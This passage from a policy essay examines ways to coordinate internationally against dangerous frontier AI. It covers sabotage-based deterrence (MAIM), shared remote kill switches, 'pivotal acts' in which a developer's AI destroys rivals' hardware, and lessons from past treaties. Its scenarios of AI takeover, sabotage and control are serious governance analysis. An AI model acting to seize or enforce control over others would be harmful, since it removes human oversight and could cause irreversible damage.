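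**A recognisable threshold.** Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a line for MAIM. MIRI considers this line dangerously late and expects developers to approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. The second point seems right, since at Anthropic, where AI already writes most of the new code, it would be hard to name the day when AI went from helping with research to doing it.

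Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, rivals would have months or years between the start of autonomous research and superintelligence, and that even vague lines can deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack. However, a vague line would restrain AI companies much less, because they move closer to autonomous research in the ordinary course of business, while countries have no everyday commercial reason to come close to attacking a power grid.

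Large data centres are hard to hide or protect from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. MIRI doubts that attacks would do more than delay a project, because developers can restore a saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly.

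Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage will become less effective as better algorithms reduce the need for huge data centres. AI might also improve computer security so much that only missiles could stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is useful even if a determined rival continues, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection and reveals its intentions. Those effects would be worth something, but they fall far short of the assured malfunction in the proposal's name.

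Controlled escalation requires each side to understand a limited attack as a warning and respond with restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, and that in a crisis someone may not know about it. They also note that racing carries a risk of nuclear war, and do not claim to know whether deterrence would raise or lower that risk. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals.

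Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object in principle to the threat of sabotage, calling it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They have a good case when the bid is real. But under MAIM the attacker alone decides whether it is real, so the unilateralist's curse applies and the most alarmed government decides for everyone. A mistaken attack could start a war, which, unlike the damage to a data centre, nobody could undo.

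A treaty could reduce this danger by normally requiring a finding from inspectors before anyone acts. MIRI would also draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can detect both more easily than they can automated research, though an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of AI.

### Sharing the power to halt

An extension of MAIM called *multi-sovereign AI deterrence* would let both an international body and individual states stop a project. The body would gather most of the world's frontier computing in a few remote sites, develop safe AI there and supervise its use. It could punish violations by cutting off access to its best models and, in serious cases, to chips. Member states would keep their own means of intervention, unlike under the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under a single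 international authority. About 30% of them acting together could switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, any state with the capability could attack a site, including one run by the body itself if somebody had captured it.

A threshold of 30% has advantages over a single veto and a majority. Suppose there are 20 members, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly wanting to halt a safe project. If any one of them could use the switch, the chance of a needless halt would be 88%. If six had to agree, it would be about 1%. Now suppose the project is dangerous, and each member has an even chance of noticing. At least six will notice 98% of the time, but a majority of at least eleven will notice only 41% of the time.

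These figures would be less favourable if the members were allies who relied on the same intelligence, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Letting each state attack alone also brings back the problem that the 30% threshold solves, because the most alarmed state could act for all, although states would presumably be slower to launch missiles than to press a switch. Putting most of the chips in a few places would also make those places worth seizing. If a host country sent soldiers into a site, it would have the hardware, and the other members would have to rely on force or on remote switches that engineers have yet to make secure.

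### Pivotal acts

Some people worried about extinction have suggested that an AI company should do the enforcing. In a *pivotal act*, the first developer to build a very powerful AI that it can control uses it to stop all other developers, for example by destroying their hardware. Supporters argue that AGI could kill everyone if it is built carelessly, and that one of the other projects will eventually make that mistake unless the first safe project shuts them all down.

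The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepted most of these premises in 2022 but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a company with such a system would not have to attack anyone, because it could show influential outsiders what the system could do, and they could then help bring in regulation.

Critch also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm, years before anyone could carry it out. Other developers learn of a company's plan from departing staff and race harder because they fear for their property and even their safety. Outside organisations become reluctant to cooperate with the company, and colleagues inside it distrust anyone who expresses doubts. If the team does obtain a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can interfere. Critch would like humanity to have ways of disabling dangerous hardware in an emergency, but does not want AI developers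 to prepare them.

People who favour pivotal acts usually expect governments to respond too late, if at all, and they are right that "humanity should regulate this" is not yet a plan. But their own plan has the flaw that preventive coordination is meant to correct. Among several developers, the one most confident that its system was safe would act first, and if it was wrong there might be no second chance. Under MAIM, a government that learned of such a plan would also have a strong reason to sabotage the developer. And the first project may not need to stop the others, since a safe and powerful AI might instead help everyone defend themselves against unsafe ones.

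### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if a future invention made mass destruction easy. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, there is no effective global government, and people's motives vary so much that some people would destroy a great deal. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

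Suppose anybody could build a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, a population of eight billion would include about 8,000 attackers. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore considers what nearly perfect prevention might require. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers intervene when they see something suspicious.

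A government with enough surveillance to find every bomb-maker could also find every dissident, so citizens who wanted to remove it would have nowhere to organise. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, which is serious by his own standards because he counts permanent global tyranny, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe. The argument for total surveillance therefore works only if the invention being watched for is more dangerous than the government itself.

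Frontier AI does not yet require that choice, because inspectors can watch data centres and leave ordinary people alone. AI would look much more like Bostrom's black ball if better algorithms brought dangerous systems within reach of home computers.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers in their treaty, including the power to track chips and AI researchers. They reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because a private company might build a superintelligence it could control, leaving between one and ten people in charge of it. This is a good answer for those who think such a system is near, but those who expect it to be far off, or expect many countries to have it at once, would see less benefit in the new police powers.

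### The lock-in paradox

An agreement meant to keep the future open may have to make some of its own rules permanent. MacAskill calls this the *lock-in paradox* in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He wants a world in which many values can compete and people can keep improving their moral views, but a group that gained enough power could end that openness for good. People may have to lock in certain institutions to prevent this much more complete lock-in.

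Democracies already do this on a small scale. To preserve voters' ability to keep making other choices, Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic democratic principles or its protection of human dignity, however large the majority in favour.

It matters which rules become permanent. A rule that nobody may take permanent control of the world leaves nearly everything else undecided, while a rule that nobody may ever build superintelligence would settle a very large question, and would be a serious mistake if people later learned to build it safely.

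The paradox becomes sharper if AI does the enforcing. Assadi points out that AGI systems need not age or die, and that people could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Such systems could enforce the same rules for as long as civilisation lasted, even if everyone came to regret those rules. Human officials are less reliable enforcers because they retire, change their minds and sometimes refuse orders, but this gives later generations a chance to abandon the rules.

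### Limits on the enforcer

An enforcement agency is less threatening if its mandate is narrow, for example if it can inspect and halt large training runs but has no army and may not use the AI systems it seizes. But as algorithms improve, smaller and smaller computers may become able to train dangerous systems, and the agency will have good reasons to ask for power over them too. Requiring the members' fresh consent for each extension would prevent the agency from growing simply by reinterpreting its own rules, although the members may then respond too slowly to a real threat.

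If one faction has a 0.5% chance of capturing the enforcement agency each year, the risk of capture is about 5% over ten years and 39% over a hundred. A short mandate reduces that risk, but a captured agency may ignore its expiry date. Expiry is more credible if the agency's funding and its access to members' territory end automatically on the same day. Governments could also set different dates for different powers, so that the right to use force lapses early while the limits on training continue.

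When more parties must approve an action, it is harder for any one of them to misuse the agency, but a violator with a veto can protect itself, as the United States or China could under the draft treaty. A better design would require more votes for actions that would do more harm if they were mistaken. A minority could order a developer to halt work temporarily, since the work could resume later, but starting a war or extending the agency's powers would need broad agreement.

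**Rights of withdrawal.** A right to withdraw protects countries from an agency that exceeds its powers, but it also gives a country that wants to race to develop frontier AI a legal way to do so. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, international law generally does not allow it unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke proposes a notice period of four months, which is fairly short. In a study of 86 agreements, about 28% of the notice periods were four months or less. He includes a right to withdraw largely because a country outside the treaty might develop frontier AI, and would omit it if there were no such country. Omitting it would remove the legal route to racing, but it would also keep every member bound to the agency if the agency went wrong.

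A compromise is to restrict when a country can withdraw. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve months' notice, and a country at war remains bound until the war is over. An AI treaty could similarly keep a country from leaving while inspectors are investigating it.

Powerful members could also bind themselves. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that a threat deters only if the other side also believes it will be safe if it cooperates. One speculative idea is for the United States to build AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure that degrade automatically if there is credible evidence that it has broken its word. Because the United States could try to evade this by building new AI systems without the mechanism, discovery of such a system would also trigger the degradation. A simpler device would stop a system from operating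 outside an agreed area. The system would only have to detect its location, whereas one designed never to strike first would have to determine who had started a fight.

All these limits depend on other countries still being able to resist an enforcer that oversteps. A government or agency with sole control of a superintelligence would have little reason to respect a veto or an expiry date. The ban on building one therefore has to apply to the enforcer too, even if it says it needs one to catch violators.

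## What past treaties show about bans and shared visions

If states find it easier to agree on what to prevent than on what to pursue, the treaties they have made since 1946 should show it. A fair test compares agreements on similar subjects, some that mainly prohibited actions and others that established a common order.

| Agreement | Type | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Common order: international ownership of atomic energy | Never adopted |
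| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Ban, with the question of ownership left open | 58 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Ban | About 125 |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Mostly bans | 118 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Ban in exchange for promised benefits | About 190 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Ban without inspections | About 190 |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | Bans plus a common order for resources | 17 |
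| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Ban with funding | 198 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Assigned targets | About 190 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Common direction, national plans | About 195 |

The number of countries that join a treaty is only a rough measure of its success. Nearly every country may join because the treaty requires little of them, and a treaty with many members can still fail if the one country able to do what it bans stays out.

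### Atomic energy in 1946 and 1963

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

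The Soviet Union did not want foreigners owning and inspecting its industry, and it would not give up its veto. It also objected to the order of the steps, because the Americans would have kept their bombs while everyone else submitted to control. The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

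The failure of the American plan for a common order is weak evidence that bans are easier to agree on, because the Soviet counterproposal was a ban and it failed too. Both proposals favoured the country that made them. Andrei Gromyko proposed a convention that would forbid making or using atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months. It included almost no inspections, so the United States would have given up its monopoly in return for a promise it had little means of checking.

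The Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded by banning only some nuclear tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators had spent years trying to ban them all but could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and finished the treaty in under two weeks. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

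The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again after signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the Americans and Soviets moved their tests underground and continued to develop new warheads. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not entered into force.

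The comparison is imperfect because both sides had large arsenals by 1963, so neither had to give up a monopoly, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders only nine months earlier. The two cases are better evidence for narrow bans that each side can check for itself than for bans in general.

### Two treaties for the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement are a better match. The same UN committee negotiated them twelve years apart, and the Moon Agreement repeats most of the Outer Space Treaty's prohibitions.

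Every major space power has joined the Outer Space Treaty. It prohibits countries from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on a celestial body, claiming the Moon or a planet as territory, or building military bases there. Conventional weapons in orbit remain legal. The treaty also calls the exploration of space "the province of all mankind", to be carried out for the benefit of all countries, but it does not require anyone to share what they gain.

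The Moon Agreement also addresses who benefits. Article 11 of the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) makes the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". The parties promise to set up an international regime for mining once mining is about to become feasible. One purpose of the regime is to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that contributed to exploration.

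Fukushima and Akiyama (2026), in *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?*, find that the main disputes in the negotiations included the common-heritage clauses, the treaty's geographical scope and the duty to report on missions. The General Assembly still adopted the Moon Agreement without a vote in December 1979. Opposition grew afterwards, particularly in the United States, where industry critics called it "a giveaway of unprecedented proportions", according to a 1982 article republished by the National Space Society. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* quotes Art Dula, a Houston lawyer, who warned that companies could not invest heavily in space if an undefined future regime might take what they had built.

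The United Nations lists 17 parties to the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. France and India signed it but never ratified it. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, eighteen months after joining the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles. In *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, Listner thinks the Saudis wanted to be free to mine in space and feared falling behind the United Arab Emirates.

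The two treaties contain nearly the same bans, so the promise to share resources is the obvious explanation for the difference in membership. The International Trade Centre's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* gives the common-heritage clause as the main reason the United States and Russia stayed out. Zecevic, in *How can international relations theory explain differences in ratifications*, reports that most scholars explain the low membership the same way.

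The phrase "common heritage" does not by itself keep countries from joining a treaty. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies it to the minerals of the deep seabed, and that convention has about 170 parties, though the United States has never joined. Most industrial countries held back until 1994, when negotiators weakened the rules on seabed mining and gave the countries that would pay for the system more control over it. The convention also offered coastal states exclusive rights they badly wanted, to resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. A common order can therefore attract wide support if it gives enough countries a concrete benefit.

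The Outer Space Treaty succeeded, but it left open whether a company may mine the Moon and keep what it extracts. Some countries have begun to answer that question themselves. The United States passed a law in 2015 that allows its companies to own such resources, and several other countries have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, which 78 countries had signed by late October 2026, are based on a similar view. When a treaty leaves a question open but doesn't forbid the steps that would settle it, the countries that can act first may settle it for everyone.

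The Outer Space Treaty provides for consultations but not for enforcement of its bans, the International Trade Centre notes. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on countries to respect the treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

Other parties do at least object to apparent breaches. When Colombia ratified the treaty in March 2024, it declared that part of the orbit above the equator belonged to Colombia. France replied in January 2025 that the declaration had no legal effect, according to UK government treaty records. Such an objection is enough to defeat a claim that exists only on paper, but it would not remove a weapon from orbit.

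### Antarctica, where the dispute is frozen

The Antarctic Treaty comes closest to barring unilateral moves while leaving open the question of who owns the territory. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own.

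Twelve countries signed the treaty in 1959. Article IV deals with the claims in three steps:

1. No country gives up its claim, or its grounds for making one, by joining. No country recognises anyone else's claim by joining either.
2. Nothing that anyone does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim.
3. Nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force.

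The second step matters most, because it removed much of the reason to race. Before 1959 a country could strengthen its claim by building a base, so its rivals had reason to build one too. Under the treaty a new base has no legal effect on ownership. Britain and Argentina could each accept this because the other would gain nothing from its bases. Like the blocs in the earlier voting example, each country preferred leaving the question open to having it settled in someone else's favour.

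The treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Each of the 29 parties with a vote may send observers to inspect any station at any time. Newer members earn a vote by doing substantial research there. The treaty has no end date. Any voting party has been able to call a review conference since 1991, but none has done so.

A later dispute about Antarctic minerals allows an even more direct comparison between a ban and a common order. In 1988 the parties finished a convention that would have regulated mining, with a commission to decide where it could take place. Australia and France refused to ratify it the next year, and it never took effect. In 1991 the same group of countries agreed to forbid mining altogether, again with no end date. From 2048 any voting party can ask for a conference to review the ban, but it will stay in force unless a binding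 system for regulating mining replaces it.

A ban was easier to agree on here partly because countries did not have to decide who could issue mining permits and collect royalties, which are powers that an owner has. But nobody was giving up much, because no company had found a deposit worth mining under the ice. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 had also made the public much more hostile to mining in cold seas and on cold coasts.

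An AI treaty could borrow from Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty by stating that nothing a country builds or learns during a halt will increase its share of control over a later joint project. This might ease the dispute over whose lead a halt preserves. Countries can freeze a territorial claim by agreeing to ignore what the claimant does, because the claim is worth little without their recognition, but a lead in AI gives its owner power whether or not anyone recognises it. The wording would therefore help only if inspectors could also prevent most of the building and learning.

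### The ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke

The Biological Weapons Convention is as close to a pure ban as any major treaty. Parties promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents for hostile purposes, but the treaty has no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972, three years after President Nixon unilaterally ended the American programme.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that looked after the documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it began to greatly expand its biological weapons programme, hiding part of it inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected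 to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Foreign governments took about two decades to learn the truth, even after an accident that killed dozens. The ban may also have made cheating more attractive, since the Soviet Union expected to have weapons that its rivals had given up. Some Soviet officials, though, apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Negotiators later spent years designing a system of inspections, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets, two objections that AI companies could also raise.

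A general ban can cover a new danger long before anyone has decided what companies must do about it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents however people make them, so it applies to methods invented since. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention and a later Security Council resolution already give a legal basis for requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. But countries would still have to agree on this interpretation, which the article predicts would be difficult at present.

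### Bans that came with benefits

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, but it was a bargain as well as a ban. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got a right to civilian nuclear technology, help in developing it and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

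The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from having any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Many members that complied believe the nuclear powers have broken their promise to pursue disarmament, and in 2017 more than 120 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone.

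This history is uncomfortable for advocates of an AI halt, because a halt would also preserve an advantage for the countries that are ahead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal ban has still lasted more than fifty years, backed by benefits and by pressure from powerful allies. The United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to abandon their weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, but no country has similar leverage over China or the United States.

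The parties to the Montreal Protocol dealt with inequality between countries by helping poorer ones pay to comply. In 1987 they agreed to cut production and use of CFCs, and later tightened the cuts into a near-total ban. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply. China and India still stayed out at first, because their people were only beginning to buy refrigerators and the substitutes for CFCs cost more. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the extra costs, and both countries joined the treaty within two years. The fund has since received more than four billion dollars.

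The parties also agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing most of the market. According to *Lessons for COP30*, the protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, they used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

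Chesterman calls the Montreal Protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. But it had the unusual advantage that chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs, and people wanted a cold refrigerator regardless of which gas was inside. Specialised AI might replace superintelligence for some purposes, such as finding new drugs, but it could not do so for a government that wants to dominate its rivals.

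The fund would have had nothing to pay for without the ban, but it also extended the ban to the two countries where use of CFCs was likely to grow most. The treaty's success is therefore evidence for prevention combined with a shared programme.

### Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators have tried both assigning duties to countries and setting a common direction. Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries accepted binding targets that together would cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. Before the negotiations finished, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target.

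All the countries that stayed in the treaty complied, although nine did so by buying credits from others. Several former communist countries met their targets easily because their heavy industry had collapsed in the early 1990s. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still grew by about half between 1990 and 2012. Full compliance had little effect on the total because the treaty bound so few of the countries whose emissions were growing.

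The Paris Agreement works more like a directional ideal. Its parties share the aim of keeping warming well below 2 degrees Celsius and trying to limit it to 1.5, and each country writes its own plan and is meant to strengthen it every five years. Nearly every country joined, but countries face no penalty for a weak plan or a missed target. More than 90% of the parties missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new plans, and the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

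When countries adopted the agreement, their policies pointed to warming of 3 to 3.5 degrees by the end of the century. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme put the figure at about 2.8 degrees under current policies, and slightly lower if countries carried out their plans. Some of that improvement comes from cheap solar panels and batteries, which countries would have bought without a treaty. Global emissions were still rising in 2024.

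The Kyoto Protocol's stricter duties drove away important countries, while the Paris Agreement kept nearly everyone by letting each country decide how much to do. A common direction seems to have helped a little on climate, where countries can make up for a slow start by doing more later. This approach would be a poor model for preventing an irreversible step, because a single country with a weak national plan could take that step.

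### Restraint before the first disaster

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to agreements on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks. They recommend drafting treaties and red lines in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly after an AI crisis. This is sensible for accidents the world can survive and learn from. An irreversible step may offer no second chance, so the more relevant cases are those in which people held back before a disaster.

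The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. Scientists have also tried to restrain several newer technologies early, mostly without treaties.

**Heritable genome editing** changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants would inherit. The Hastings Center's *Towards Navigating Danger and Promise Together* recounts that the first international summit on human genome editing met in December 2015, within months of a call for one. Its organisers judged clinical use irresponsible until researchers had shown it to be safe and society broadly agreed to it. He Jiankui used it clinically anyway in 2018, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A further summit in 2023 concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". About 75 countries prohibit it by law or policy, but there is no global treaty. In 2025 several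 American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing, and scientific societies responded by calling for a ten-year moratorium.

**Solar geoengineering** is harder to restrain, because a country that wanted cooler weather could impose its choice on everyone. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to a non-binding limit on large projects, but governments don't share an aversion to the technology. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, several African countries wanted a commitment not to use it while others wanted more research, and governments could not agree even on a resolution. Harvard researchers cancelled a small outdoor experiment that year after long opposition, but a private company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles.

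Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, spread widely and be impossible to remove. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria. Several of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. Participants at conferences in 2025 widely supported not building a living mirror organism, but they agreed less on which earlier steps to restrict, since mirror molecules might make useful medicines.

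So far the restraint on mirror life looks like the best recent example of preventive coordination. It is also one of the easiest cases, because the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, no company depended on making one, and no government expected one to give it power.

### What 224 studies found

Single cases are easy to choose selectively. Steven Hoffman and colleagues at the Global Strategy Lab in Canada searched more than 24,000 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties with more than two parties. They published the results in 2022. They found 224 studies, of which 82 reported enough detail for a combined statistical analysis, covering 53 treaties according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

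Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they can ignore the treaties with few consequences.

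Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms in treaties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. These findings weaken the case for proposals that would rely on AI companies publishing reports, and cast doubt on Finke's assumption that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

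Treaties also seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. That gives some support to starting an AI treaty with the United States and China. But the review left out two-party treaties, so it doesn't cover the American–Soviet agreements that such a treaty would most resemble.

The review does not compare bans with shared visions, so it does not directly show which works better. It also depends on what researchers can measure. They can count working children before and after a treaty, but they cannot easily count the nuclear weapons that countries would have put in orbit without the Outer Space Treaty. If a ban completely prevents a rare catastrophe, the data look the same as if nobody had planned to do what it bans.

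Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller ones from ratification and none from entry into force, as Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He and his colleagues take this as a sign that treaties work mainly by changing attitudes during negotiations. But governments may sign after they have already decided to change course, in which case the treaty would not have caused the change.

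### Did states ban what they did not want?

The same doubt applies to nearly every successful ban in this history. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries often keep their treaties because the treaties require little more than the countries would have done anyway.

A treaty with a higher compliance rate can be a worse model to copy, because it may have changed the behaviour of fewer countries. Suppose 100 countries sign a ban on something that only 4 of them would otherwise have done, and the ban stops 2 of those. Compliance is 98%, but the treaty has changed the behaviour of only 2 countries. If 100 countries instead sign a ban on something that 60 of them would otherwise have done, and it stops 30, compliance is only 70%, but the treaty has changed the behaviour of 15 times as many countries.

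Many of the bans seem to have covered things that states could give up at little loss. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate than bombs in orbit. The partial test ban let the nuclear powers keep testing underground, and nobody was ready to mine Antarctica. States accepted these bans more readily because they expected to lose little. Bans gained more members than shared visions did, but this may partly reflect what the drafters chose to ban.

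Selection could also explain some of the apparent benefit of enforcement. Governments that intend to comply have little to fear from penalties, so they may accept them more readily. But negotiators may also insist on penalties where they expect cheating, in which case the statistics would understate how much enforcement helps. The review cannot separate these effects, because nobody assigns enforcement clauses to treaties at random.

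A ban can be useful even when nobody currently wants the forbidden thing, because people may want it later and an early rule can make it harder to act on that wish. Antarctica may hold oil, and more countries can reach it now than in 1959. Some bans have also clearly changed behaviour. South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, although the end of the Cold War and of apartheid gave it other reasons. The ban on CFCs forced companies to redesign billions of dollars' worth of products.

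Frontier AI is one of the hard cases, because the governments and companies that a halt would bind are spending enormous sums to build what it would forbid. The Outer Space Treaty is therefore a weak precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol are closer. In both, the parties backed the ban with inspections or trade restrictions and gave something in return to the countries that held back. The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest precedent for what a great power might do if it signed a ban on something it still wanted and expected nobody to check.

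## What governments and companies have agreed on AI

By early December 2026, no group of countries had agreed on a treaty that forbids any kind of frontier AI development. Governments had issued declarations and meeting summaries, and companies had made voluntary promises. The government texts still show what rival governments will endorse, and whether they sign more readily when a text is about avoiding harm or building a shared future.

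| Agreement | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | Limits on dangerous models | Most leading companies | One company |
| Biden–Xi understanding (November 2024) | Human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
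| Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Spreading the benefits of AI | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Testing, reporting, a possible new institution | Not signed | Not signed |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Evaluation, reporting and shutdown | Companies only | Not signed |

The number of signatories is a poor measure of agreement, because the hosts chose whom to invite. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley Park, and every country that came signed. More than a hundred countries were represented at the 2025 Paris summit, and about sixty endorsed its statement. The actions of the United States and China are more informative, since no halt could work without them.

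### From Bletchley to Delhi

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. China signed two weeks after the United States tightened controls on chip exports to it, so the two governments could acknowledge a common danger during a trade dispute. But the signatories promised only to study the risks together and to write their own policies. Although the agreement was about harm, it also endorsed a modest positive goal, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" AI.

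At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. No government has signed anything so close to a prohibition on frontier AI. However, each company chooses its own level and judges whether its models have reached it.

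Such promises are hard for one company to keep alone. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

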